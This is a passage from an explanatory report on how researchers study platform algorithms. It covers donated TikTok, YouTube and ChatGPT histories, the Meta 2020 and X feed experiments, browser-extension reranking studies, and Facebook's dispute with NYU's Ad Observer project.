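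Researchers have to look up each video's details after the donation, and by then some videos are no longer available. Zannettou and colleagues retrieved details for 83% of their videos, and *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports retrieving them for about 70% of each donor's history. These losses matter most in studies of harmful content, because TikTok deletes videos that break its rules.

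Suppose a donor saw 1,000 videos, of which 30 were harmful. TikTok later deletes 20 of those, and 150 harmless videos disappear for other reasons. The researchers can open 830 videos and find ten harmful ones, so they report that 1.2% of the videos were harmful instead of 3%. If participants donated every week, researchers could save most videos before they disappeared, but even more people would probably drop out.

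YouTube creates a worse problem because deleted videos can disappear from the viewing history. When Karnam and colleagues requested the same account's data again, 12% of the entries in an earlier file were missing. Most were advertisements, and the rest were videos that no longer existed.

None of the files records why the platform showed an item. TikTok's history does not mark which videos were advertisements, and none of the three platforms told users why they had been targeted with a particular advertisement. Karnam and colleagues argue that this may fall short of the GDPR's requirement to give people meaningful information about automated decisions. A donated history is good evidence of exposure, but researchers can only infer personalisation from it, as Vombatkere and colleagues did. The platforms hold the ranking data that could show whether personalisation occurred, and researchers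 have to request it under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

### Donated chatbot histories

ChatGPT also lets users export their data. The exported file contains the full text of each answer, so researchers do not have to retrieve the content later, as they do with TikTok's file.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 138,000 conversations from 300 heavy users, about half of them American. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to go next rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

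The researchers argue that donated histories show more natural behaviour than WildChat, a public collection of conversations from users who knew in advance that others would see their chats. Donors averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation, compared with 2.6 for similarly active WildChat users. Knowing they would be observed may explain part of the difference, but WildChat users were also on a different service, perhaps for different tasks.

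Other projects have recruited outside Europe and the United States. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines health conversations from the same four countries. Software removed names and other identifying details, but *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) investigates what such logs can still reveal. For that study, 212 Indian donors also shared their Google searches and YouTube histories. This method needs no plugin and comes close to Robin's aim of following one person across several services, but each added history makes the donor easier to identify.

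A chat log shows the answers ChatGPT gave the donor, but not those another user would have received. Asking a fresh account the same questions months later is a poor control, because the model may have changed in the meantime.

### Proposed limits on the right of access

Collecting donated viewing histories depends on platforms honouring users' requests for their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, it would let companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Helping a university study TikTok could count as such a purpose.

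EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the European Commission's proposed change to people's right to request their data would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and profiling. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data-protection authorities want the test for abuse to depend on whether the person intends to abuse the right. Under that test, someone who openly requests their data for research should be safe from refusal. In October 2026 the member states agreed their position for negotiations with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). If the Commission's wording survives those talks, a platform could try to refuse requests from anyone who says they are taking part in a study.

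## Facebook, Instagram and X: experiments that change the feed

None of the designs described so far can show whether a feed changes what people think. People with strong political views fill their feeds with politics, so users with political feeds would hold stronger views than other users even if the feeds had no influence. To test for an influence, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen participants and later compare their views with those of participants whose feeds stayed the same. Researchers can ask the company to make the change, use a setting that the platform offers to everyone, or alter the feed themselves in the participant's browser.

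### Three months without the algorithm

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with American academics during the presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. In one experiment, some consenting users got a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the algorithmic one. About 40,000 people volunteered through invitations in their feeds, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

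The chronological feed changed what people saw, as the academic team reported in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023):

| Type of content | Average share, Facebook | Change on Facebook | Average share, Instagram | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
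| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

These are relative changes. The 68.8% increase on Facebook was a rise from about 2.6 to 4.4 posts from untrustworthy sources in every hundred.

People with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms. The control group spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, and the chronological group 37% more, a reduction of 21% (1 − 1.37/1.73). The news report said that the chronological group spent about half as much time as the control group, apparently because 37 is about half of 73. The volunteers in both groups were unusually heavy users.

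After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party compared with their own), in how polarised they were on issues, or in political knowledge. Meta ran two other experiments on Facebook. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other reduced posts from sources that shared their politics. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarisation, although people who no longer saw reshared posts knew less about the news.

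The experiment was large enough to detect small effects. If the 40,000 volunteers were split evenly between two platforms and two feeds, each group would have had about 10,000 people. By the formula used for the Instacart study, the smallest reliably detectable difference would then be 2.8 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.04 standard deviations. The true threshold also depends on how many people answered the surveys and how well their earlier answers predicted their later ones. An experiment of this size could detect most effects that would matter to an individual, but it could miss a very small shift across millions of people.

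Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might have been too short, that people had already used the platforms for many years, or that participants also got information elsewhere.

### Emergency changes to the control feed

During the experiment, Meta was changing the algorithm being tested. Around the election, the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the published paper had not reported these changes, although they altered the control group's feed during the study.

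Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the temporary changes using a separate set of Facebook data on views of news articles. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. The published paper had reported that this share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the 68.8% increase from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary changes could account for much of this gap.

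If a 24% cut left the control feed with 2.6 untrustworthy posts per hundred, it would have had roughly 3.4 without the cut (2.6/0.76). The chronological feed's 4.4 would then be about 28% higher instead of 69% higher. On these figures, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a much smaller margin.

The calculation assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole drop, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. None of these assumptions is certain. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their study period only partly overlaps with the experiment and that they counted untrustworthy content differently. They rated websites, whereas the experiment's researchers checked whether the person posting had been reported at least twice. A surge in false claims after the election may also have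 hidden part of the changes' effect, so the 24% could be too low. The public does not know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did.

The researchers had acknowledged in the published paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, since the only systematic difference between them was the feed. But the researchers estimated a narrower effect than most readers would assume, that of replacing Facebook's algorithm as it was in late 2020, emergency measures included, and not the algorithm people used in an ordinary month. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, could not have prevented this problem because platforms do not have to register their changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could improve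 its algorithm during the study.

### What Meta controlled

Many readers also wondered whether academics could study Meta independently while working with it. Meta paid for the research, and University College Dublin, where one of Bagchi's co-authors works, noted that the company also supplied 12 co-authors for the paper on the chronological feed. The academics took no money from Meta, chose the research questions and had the final say over the text. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not block publication.

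Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years, attending hundreds of meetings and conducting 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the partnership should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner described several ways in which Meta shaped the work without censoring it:

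- The academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they never held individual users' raw data.
- Some academics wanted to invent new kinds of ranking and test them. Meta allowed only changes that did not require new features, such as a chronological feed.
- Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to have the smallest effects. Experiments were also quicker to analyse, so Wagner could not tell whether the company was trying to make a good first impression.
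- One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was told no. After the journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that such data could have been provided.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer other information. Outsiders who do not know what data exist may therefore never ask for them.

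The two sides also disagreed about what the findings meant. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the results added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner, some of the academics and the journal *Science* thought Meta was overstating the findings, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Few people claim that social media is the only cause of polarisation, and evidence against that claim does little to settle whether it is one of the causes.

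### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run their experiment without X's help because the platform lets users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. They paid people to use one or the other in the summer of 2023, less than a year after Elon Musk bought the company.

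The polling firm YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel and screened out 3,434 who used X less than several times a month. Of the rest, 6,043 completed a first survey, during which each was randomly assigned a feed. They earned $0.50 for that survey and another $2.50 for using the assigned feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed both surveys.

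Before the study, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. Some chronological-feed users turned the algorithm on, some algorithmic-feed users turned it off, and the rest of each group kept the feed they had.

| | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
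|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for Republican policy priorities (0–100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The score in the first row measures how closely a participant's policy priorities matched the issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It rose by 4.7 points when people turned the algorithm on (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). When people turned the algorithm off, the score rose by 0.9 points instead of falling, a change that could easily be due to chance.

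Across questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The algorithm had no detectable effect in either direction on party identification or affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party).

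One significant and one insignificant result do not by themselves prove that the two effects differ. If turning the algorithm off undid the effect of turning it on, the two changes would add up to about zero. For policy priorities, the sum is 4.7 + 0.9 = 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 (calculated from the published interval and P value). If the true sum were zero, a sum this far from it would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. For the Trump question, the sum is 4.5 with a standard error of about 2.7, which is weaker evidence. The asymmetry is probably real, but the result for any single question does not prove it.

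### The feed people were assigned and the feed they used

The 4.7 points are an intention-to-treat effect, the difference between groups as assigned, whether or not participants complied. Some people who had agreed to use the algorithmic feed will have gone back to the chronological one, but the researchers still counted them in the algorithmic group:

intention-to-treat effect = 42.5 − 37.8 = 4.7 points

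Leaving out the people who ignored their instructions would undo the randomisation, because the groups are comparable only if everyone is counted in the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose that people who dislike conservative posts are the most likely to abandon the algorithmic feed. Removing them would leave a more conservative group, and the algorithm would appear to have made people more conservative.

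In the second survey, 85.38% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could also check the setting for people who had installed their browser extension, and 89.15% of these were on their assigned feed. This check is more reliable for each person than a self-report, but it covers only a small group who had agreed to install software and may have been more cooperative than the rest.

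To estimate the effect on people who did comply, researchers divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference that assignment made to the feed people used. If 85.4% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed used it, and 14.6% of those assigned to the chronological feed also did, then

effect on compliers = 4.7 / (0.854 − 0.146) = 6.6 points

With the observed compliance rate, the result would be 6.0. These figures assume that compliance was the same in every group and that everyone used a single feed throughout, but many people probably used both. Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effect on compliers and found it very similar to the intention-to-treat effect. A gap of one or two points is small compared with a confidence interval eight points wide.

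Dropouts are a separate problem because their final opinions are unknown, so an intention-to-treat analysis cannot include them. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 18% did not complete the second. The published dropout rates are a little higher, apparently because they also count people who left the first survey partway through. These rates were almost identical for the two assigned feeds (about 22% each), but slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%). The researchers calculated how much the results could change if dropouts differed from those who stayed, and concluded that dropouts did not explain their findings.

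### Why turning it off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Their extension saved the first 100 posts in each participant's chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, liberal posts 1.0 point and posts from political activists 5.9 points. Posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one.

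Suppose Ruth has always used the chronological feed and turns the algorithm on. It shows her a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she then turns the algorithm off, she will still see his posts, because the chronological feed lists everything from the accounts she follows, including those she found through the algorithm.

The data fit this explanation. People who turned the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, and people who turned it off did not unfollow them. At the end of the study, posts from conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people assigned to turn the algorithm on than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. That difference came only from whom they followed. It is larger than the 2.9 points the algorithm added directly, but it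 comes from a small group and the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Nobody randomly assigned people to follow activists, so participants may have changed their minds first and then followed accounts they agreed with. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the sample to match the two groups on such traits left the results much the same, but the groups may still have differed in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

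Another difficulty is that many people on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithmic feed before, since it is the default. If its effects lasted indefinitely, turning it on again should have changed little. The effects may fade over the years, or the 2023 algorithm may have recommended different accounts from the version these users had left.

### Rereading the Meta result

Facebook and Instagram users had spent years with ranked feeds before the 2020 experiment, so the researchers could test only the effect of removing them. Removing ranking for three months did not noticeably change users' attitudes, and the same test on X also found no effect on attitudes. But if people had already followed pages and joined groups that the algorithm recommended, a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from those sources. The Meta experiment therefore cannot rule out that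 ranking had influenced these users earlier.

Messing, a researcher at New York University, had raised a similar concern in a letter about the Meta papers, warning that recommendations of friends, pages and groups might polarise the networks that people build. The academics' missing data on connections mattered because studying these recommendations would require knowing whom people connected with and whether the platform had suggested them.

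The X experiment does not show that Facebook's algorithm had a hidden effect, because the two platforms have different users, content and owners. The studies also agree on affective polarisation, since the X experiment found no effect on it even when people turned the algorithm on. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, called the results complementary rather than contradictory in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

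Experiments in which people leave a platform provide some indirect support for the explanation, because people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In 2020, people who deactivated it were somewhat less likely to report voting for Trump, but this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

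Munger argues in *Seeing Like a Newsfeed* that deactivation is at least a clear treatment, whereas changes to a ranking algorithm are harder to interpret. Switching to a chronological feed changes several things at once. The feed may contain less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content, as it did on Facebook, and their effects could cancel out. To find out which kind of post matters, researchers have to change one kind and leave the rest alone.

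### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed people's X feeds without the company's permission. *Science* published the study in 2025. The researchers recruited Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had them install an extension for Chrome or Edge. When a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight.

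The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. These came from other participants' feeds because the researchers could not access all the posts on X. The feed took about three seconds longer to load in every group, including the controls, so the delay could not explain any difference between them.

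The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. For the first three days the extension changed nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline, and the changes applied for the other seven. The 1,256 participants who finished rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm):

- With fewer hostile posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06).
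- With more hostile posts, they felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

Each interval almost includes zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are stronger, because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants (74%) said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

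Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 posts, in one experiment and raised it by 23%, or about four posts, in the other, yet the effects on feelings were similar in size. A few hostile posts placed prominently may matter more than a larger number that people are used to, but the intervals are so wide that the similarity could also be due to chance.

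The design raises an ethical question because researchers deliberately showed some participants more hostile material. Those participants reported feeling about five points angrier on a 100-point scale while using the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. All participants had consented, though telling them exactly what would change could have affected their answers. This question does not arise in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, which assigned people only to settings that anyone could choose.

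### Five new algorithms for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on a much larger scale in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their extension changed the desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit together from September 2024 to February 2025. They invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms, had expert judges choose three, and added two of their own. One of the five moved constructive posts up, and another also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that both Democrats and Republicans were likely to value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

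Taken together, the five algorithms reduced the researchers' index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. A randomly chosen person from the treated groups would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time. Two algorithms had statistically significant effects individually: the one that moved constructive posts up and outrage down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). The study was too small to show that these two worked better than the other three.

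Stray and colleagues had named ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly: polarisation, time spent on the platforms, and people's reported experience, which became slightly worse. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. Support for partisan violence did not change, and adding news did not improve people's knowledge of the news. The reported P value for polarisation is below 0.05, but a strict correction for ten outcomes would require one below 0.005, so this result needs replication.

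Stray and colleagues compare their result with Piccardi's, but the two numbers measure different things. Stray's study found that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points. Part of that change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 in Piccardi's study. Both teams also express their effects as years of rising polarisation in the United States, about two and a half years in Stray's case. This makes a small effect sound large, and it does not mean that the algorithms reversed whatever caused the rise.

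Stray and colleagues' sample is harder to interpret than the one on X. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, they analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Only 3,739 responded to the final survey. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would include everyone assigned to an algorithm, because an annoying feed might lead people to remove the extension in the first week, and excluding them could bias the results. The researchers found no sign that people left at different rates in different groups, which makes this bias less likely.

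Other researchers use extensions to test different parts of the page. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, recruited 1,810 Facebook users and either hid nearly all their advertisements or replaced the microtargeted ones. The same approach could show whether targeted advertising affects what people buy. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a way to change content inside Reddit's own interface, so researchers do not have to use an imitation of the site.

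### What each experiment can and cannot show

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Algorithmic to chronological | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | None detected, but views on issues changed when it was turned on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or up | Seven days | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 or fell by 2.5 points |
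| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms | Up to six months | Gap between the parties fell by 1.5 points |

The Meta and X experiments estimate the effect of a real product as the company designed it. The extension experiments test feeds that no platform offered, so they can show that a kind of post affects people without showing how much of it the platform's algorithm adds. Piccardi and colleagues reordered posts that X had already selected, or added posts from other participants' feeds. Their result shows that hostile posts can influence feelings, but not that X's algorithm had made people more hostile than a chronological feed would have.

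Extensions also work only in desktop browsers. If someone does two-thirds of their scrolling on a phone, an extension changes only a third of what they see, and its measured effect will probably be smaller than if the same change were made on every device. Piccardi and colleagues reduced this problem by telling participants to use X only on the web, but people willing to do that are not typical users. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because less than 5% of their feeds was political.

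Payment affects what the studies can measure. Piccardi and colleagues paid $20 to participants who finished and asked them to use X every day. This gave people a reason to stay even if they would normally have left because the feed had become dull, so the lack of a detectable change in time spent is weak evidence about what ordinary users would do. Paying enough participants is also expensive. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), a call for entries from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put the cost of testing one algorithm at about $50,000.

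The short studies cannot show whether effects last. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is long enough for users to adjust, since industry experience suggests adjustment takes about three months. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings, and X has since replaced the algorithm that Gauthier and colleagues tested.

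All four experiments changed only their participants' feeds. If a platform moved hostile posts down for everyone, politicians and activists might write fewer of them, and users who felt less hostile might share fewer. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, though the effect could be smaller if authors learned to write posts that the new algorithm classified as constructive. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if different shares of users had a chronological feed. In the model, people engage less on average but spread their attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow. The model does not let them discover new accounts, so it cannot capture the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

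To measure these wider effects, researchers would have to randomise whole communities of connected users, which an extension can do only if nearly everyone in a community installs it. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source recommendation tools for Bluesky and other apps on the same underlying network. Users of these apps can choose who ranks their feed, so researchers could test an algorithm there on both phones and computers, but only among people who had chosen to try it.

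## Political advertising on Facebook: the Ad Observatory and the law on scraping

Piccardi's and Stray's teams altered people's feeds without asking the platforms. A platform can invoke its terms of service, its contract with users, against research tools it objects to. Facebook did so in 2021 against a New York University (NYU) project on political advertising.

### Volunteers who shared their advertisements

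In 2017 people could see a Facebook advertisement only if Facebook put it in their own feed. Journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, wanted voters to be able to check what campaigns were telling other people. That September they released a browser extension that copied the advertisements in volunteers' feeds, and software picked out the political ones for a public database. Julia Angwin, who led the work, recalls in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) that in 2019 Facebook blocked the extension from reading targeting information. A team at NYU then took over the project.

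The NYU team, led by doctoral candidate Laura Edelson and professor Damon McCoy, released a new extension called Ad Observer in March 2020. It collected Facebook and YouTube advertisements, along with the information Facebook gives users who click "Why am I seeing this ad?". That information includes some of the criteria the advertiser chose, such as "married men" or "African-American culture" (Edelson, 2021, *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*). The extension had about 6,500 users in October 2020 and 16,000 by August 2021. The team published the results on a website, the Ad Observatory, alongside data from Facebook's own archive.

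### What Facebook's archive left out

Facebook had opened that archive, the Ad Library, in May 2018. For each political advertisement it lists who paid, roughly how much, how many times people saw it, and the age, gender and location of the audience. It did not give the targeting criteria.

An advertiser chooses an audience for an advertisement, and Facebook's software then decides which members of that audience see it. Suppose 70% of the people who saw an advertisement about pensions were over 55. The campaign may have asked for older people, or it may have asked for all adults and the software favoured older ones. The Ad Library would show the same 70% in both cases. If the volunteers' records show that the campaign asked for all adults, the software probably caused the skew. However, the records come from Facebook's own explanations, which earlier research had found inadequate, so the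 campaign may have used a criterion that is missing from the explanation.

The library has since closed part of this gap. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), the library has provided aggregated targeting information for every political advertiser since 2022, but not through the interface researchers use to download data in bulk. Aggregated figures can show that a campaign targeted both young women and retired men, but not which message went to which group.

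The archive was also missing advertisements. Facebook expects advertisers to declare political advertisements and uses software, with some human review, to catch the rest. Any it misses disappear from the Ad Library as soon as they stop running. Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, the NYU team found 11 advertisements for Joe Biden that did not state who had paid for them, on the page of Mitú, a media company for young Latinos. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Promised To Label Political Ads* (2020) reported that they were "paid partnerships", similar to an influencer's sponsored posts. Facebook left such partnerships out of the archive and also exempted approved news publishers.

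### How many were missing

Edelson told Congress that data from the volunteers demonstrated that the archive lacked more than 100,000 political advertisements. The closest published figure, 116,963, came from a different method. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, aimed to visit the Ad Library's web pages once a day from July 2020 to February 2021, saving every advertisement by 215,030 advertisers before it could vanish. That gave them 33.8 million advertisements. Among those that the advertiser had not declared, the results were:

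| | Facebook labelled it political | Facebook did not |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | Not part of the comparison |

Facebook's decision was wrong for 83% of these advertisements, or (40,191 + 116,963) / 189,641. Facebook identified 22% of the political advertisements that advertisers had not declared. The data also contained 4.2 million advertisements labelled as political, nearly all of them declared by the advertisers, so the political advertisements Facebook missed were under 3% of the total. The 83% that a critic might cite and the 3% that a company might cite to defend its archive are both accurate.

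Edelson seems to have confused two such figures when she told Angwin in their interview that Facebook caught about 90% of the advertisements that advertisers did not voluntarily disclose. An earlier study by her team had found that Facebook failed to identify 9.7% of all political advertisements, not 9.7% of the undisclosed ones.

The figures in the table are also less exact than they look. Le Pochat and colleagues estimated the 40,191 by hand-labelling a sample of American advertisements, finding that 55% were not political, and applying that rate worldwide. They counted missed advertisements only for clearly political advertisers, such as parties and candidates, whose advertisements must all be declared, so the count presumably leaves out others that Facebook missed.

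The volunteers could not have supplied such an estimate, because sixteen thousand people see a tiny fraction of Facebook's advertisements and people who install a tool to monitor political advertising are not typical users. But one volunteer's record is enough to prove that a particular advertisement ran and is missing from the Ad Library. The volunteers' records also show how Facebook explained an advertisement to the person who received it, which the Ad Library does not.

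Detection matters most when a platform bans all political advertising, because any that remains is undeclared. After the 2020 election, Facebook suspended political advertising in the United States for four months. Le Pochat's team found 1,018 advertisers that had previously run only political advertisements and went on to run 71,426 undeclared ones. Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped accepting political advertising in the European Union in October 2025, so researchers can no longer use an archive of declared advertisements to see who is still running political advertisements there.

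### Facebook closes the accounts

In the summer of 2020, Facebook told the NYU team that the extension broke its terms. In October it sent a formal letter demanding that they switch off the extension and delete the data volunteers had donated within 45 days. Talks continued until 3 August 2021, when Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts.

Mike Clark, a Facebook product director, made the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021). He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and scraped usernames, links to profiles and targeting explanations, not all of which are public. He added that it collected data about users who had never installed it, and that the researchers had put their data in a public database. The researchers had also declined Facebook's offer of a larger set of targeting data from the 2020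 election under controlled conditions.

Edelson answered that the "users" were advertisers. Nobody can advertise on Facebook without a public page, and the names the extension collected belonged to organisations such as ExxonMobil or Biden for President. *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* describes two reviews of the extension by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The reviews support Edelson, finding that the extension collected no personal posts and nothing about volunteers' friends. Mozilla was not neutral, since it had encouraged people to install the extension, but the code was public and Clark's post does not identify any ordinary person whose data the extension took.

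The offer of alternative data was a more serious argument, because a controlled data set can protect privacy and cover far more people than 16,000 volunteers. But the team mainly wanted to find political advertisements that Facebook failed to recognise, and the data set listed only those it had recognised. The researchers would also have had to trust the company's figures, and by the time Edelson testified in September, journalists had reported two major errors in data Facebook gave to researchers.

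Facebook did not block the extension, which kept collecting data. The researchers lost access to the Ad Library's bulk interface and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for following public posts, because both depended on their personal accounts. The Ad Observatory drew most of its data from the library, so the website stopped, as did a private tool for groups monitoring hate speech. Edelson took this as proof that privacy was a pretext. Facebook may have had other reasons for leaving the extension alone, since suing a university or disabling a tool that thousands of voters had chosen to install would have been damaging for the company. Still, its action ended research unrelated to the alleged privacy violation, which continued.

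### The FTC's letter

Clark had linked the decision to an FTC order that requires Facebook to run a privacy programme. Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not require the closures. The FTC said Facebook was free to exempt good-faith research in the public interest, and that it hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* reported that Facebook said the researchers had broken its own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order.

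The letter did less than many accounts imply. Levine wrote that the agency does not settle individual disputes between Facebook and others. He neither found that the extension complied with Facebook's terms nor ordered the company to restore the accounts, which were still closed when Edelson testified seven weeks later.

### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

The news from New York prompted AlgorithmWatch, the German non-profit behind the 2017 election searches, to describe its own dispute with Facebook, which owns Instagram. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that sent AlgorithmWatch the posts in their Instagram feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded from these posts that Instagram probably favoured pictures showing certain kinds of bodies, and that politicians reached more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook rejected both findings. AlgorithmWatch conceded at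 the time that it could not audit the algorithm precisely, but in a later article, *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*, it wrote that the project had shown Instagram was "strong-arming" people into showing skin.

In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke Facebook's ban on automated collection, and that the company would have to move to "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue, ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data, apart from anonymised copies held by media partners (AlgorithmWatch, 2021). A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them." Both sides may be describing the conversation honestly. The cost of a legal fight with a trillion-dollar company is a reason for a small organisation to stop, even if the organisation would probably win.

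### Contract: what breaking the terms can cost

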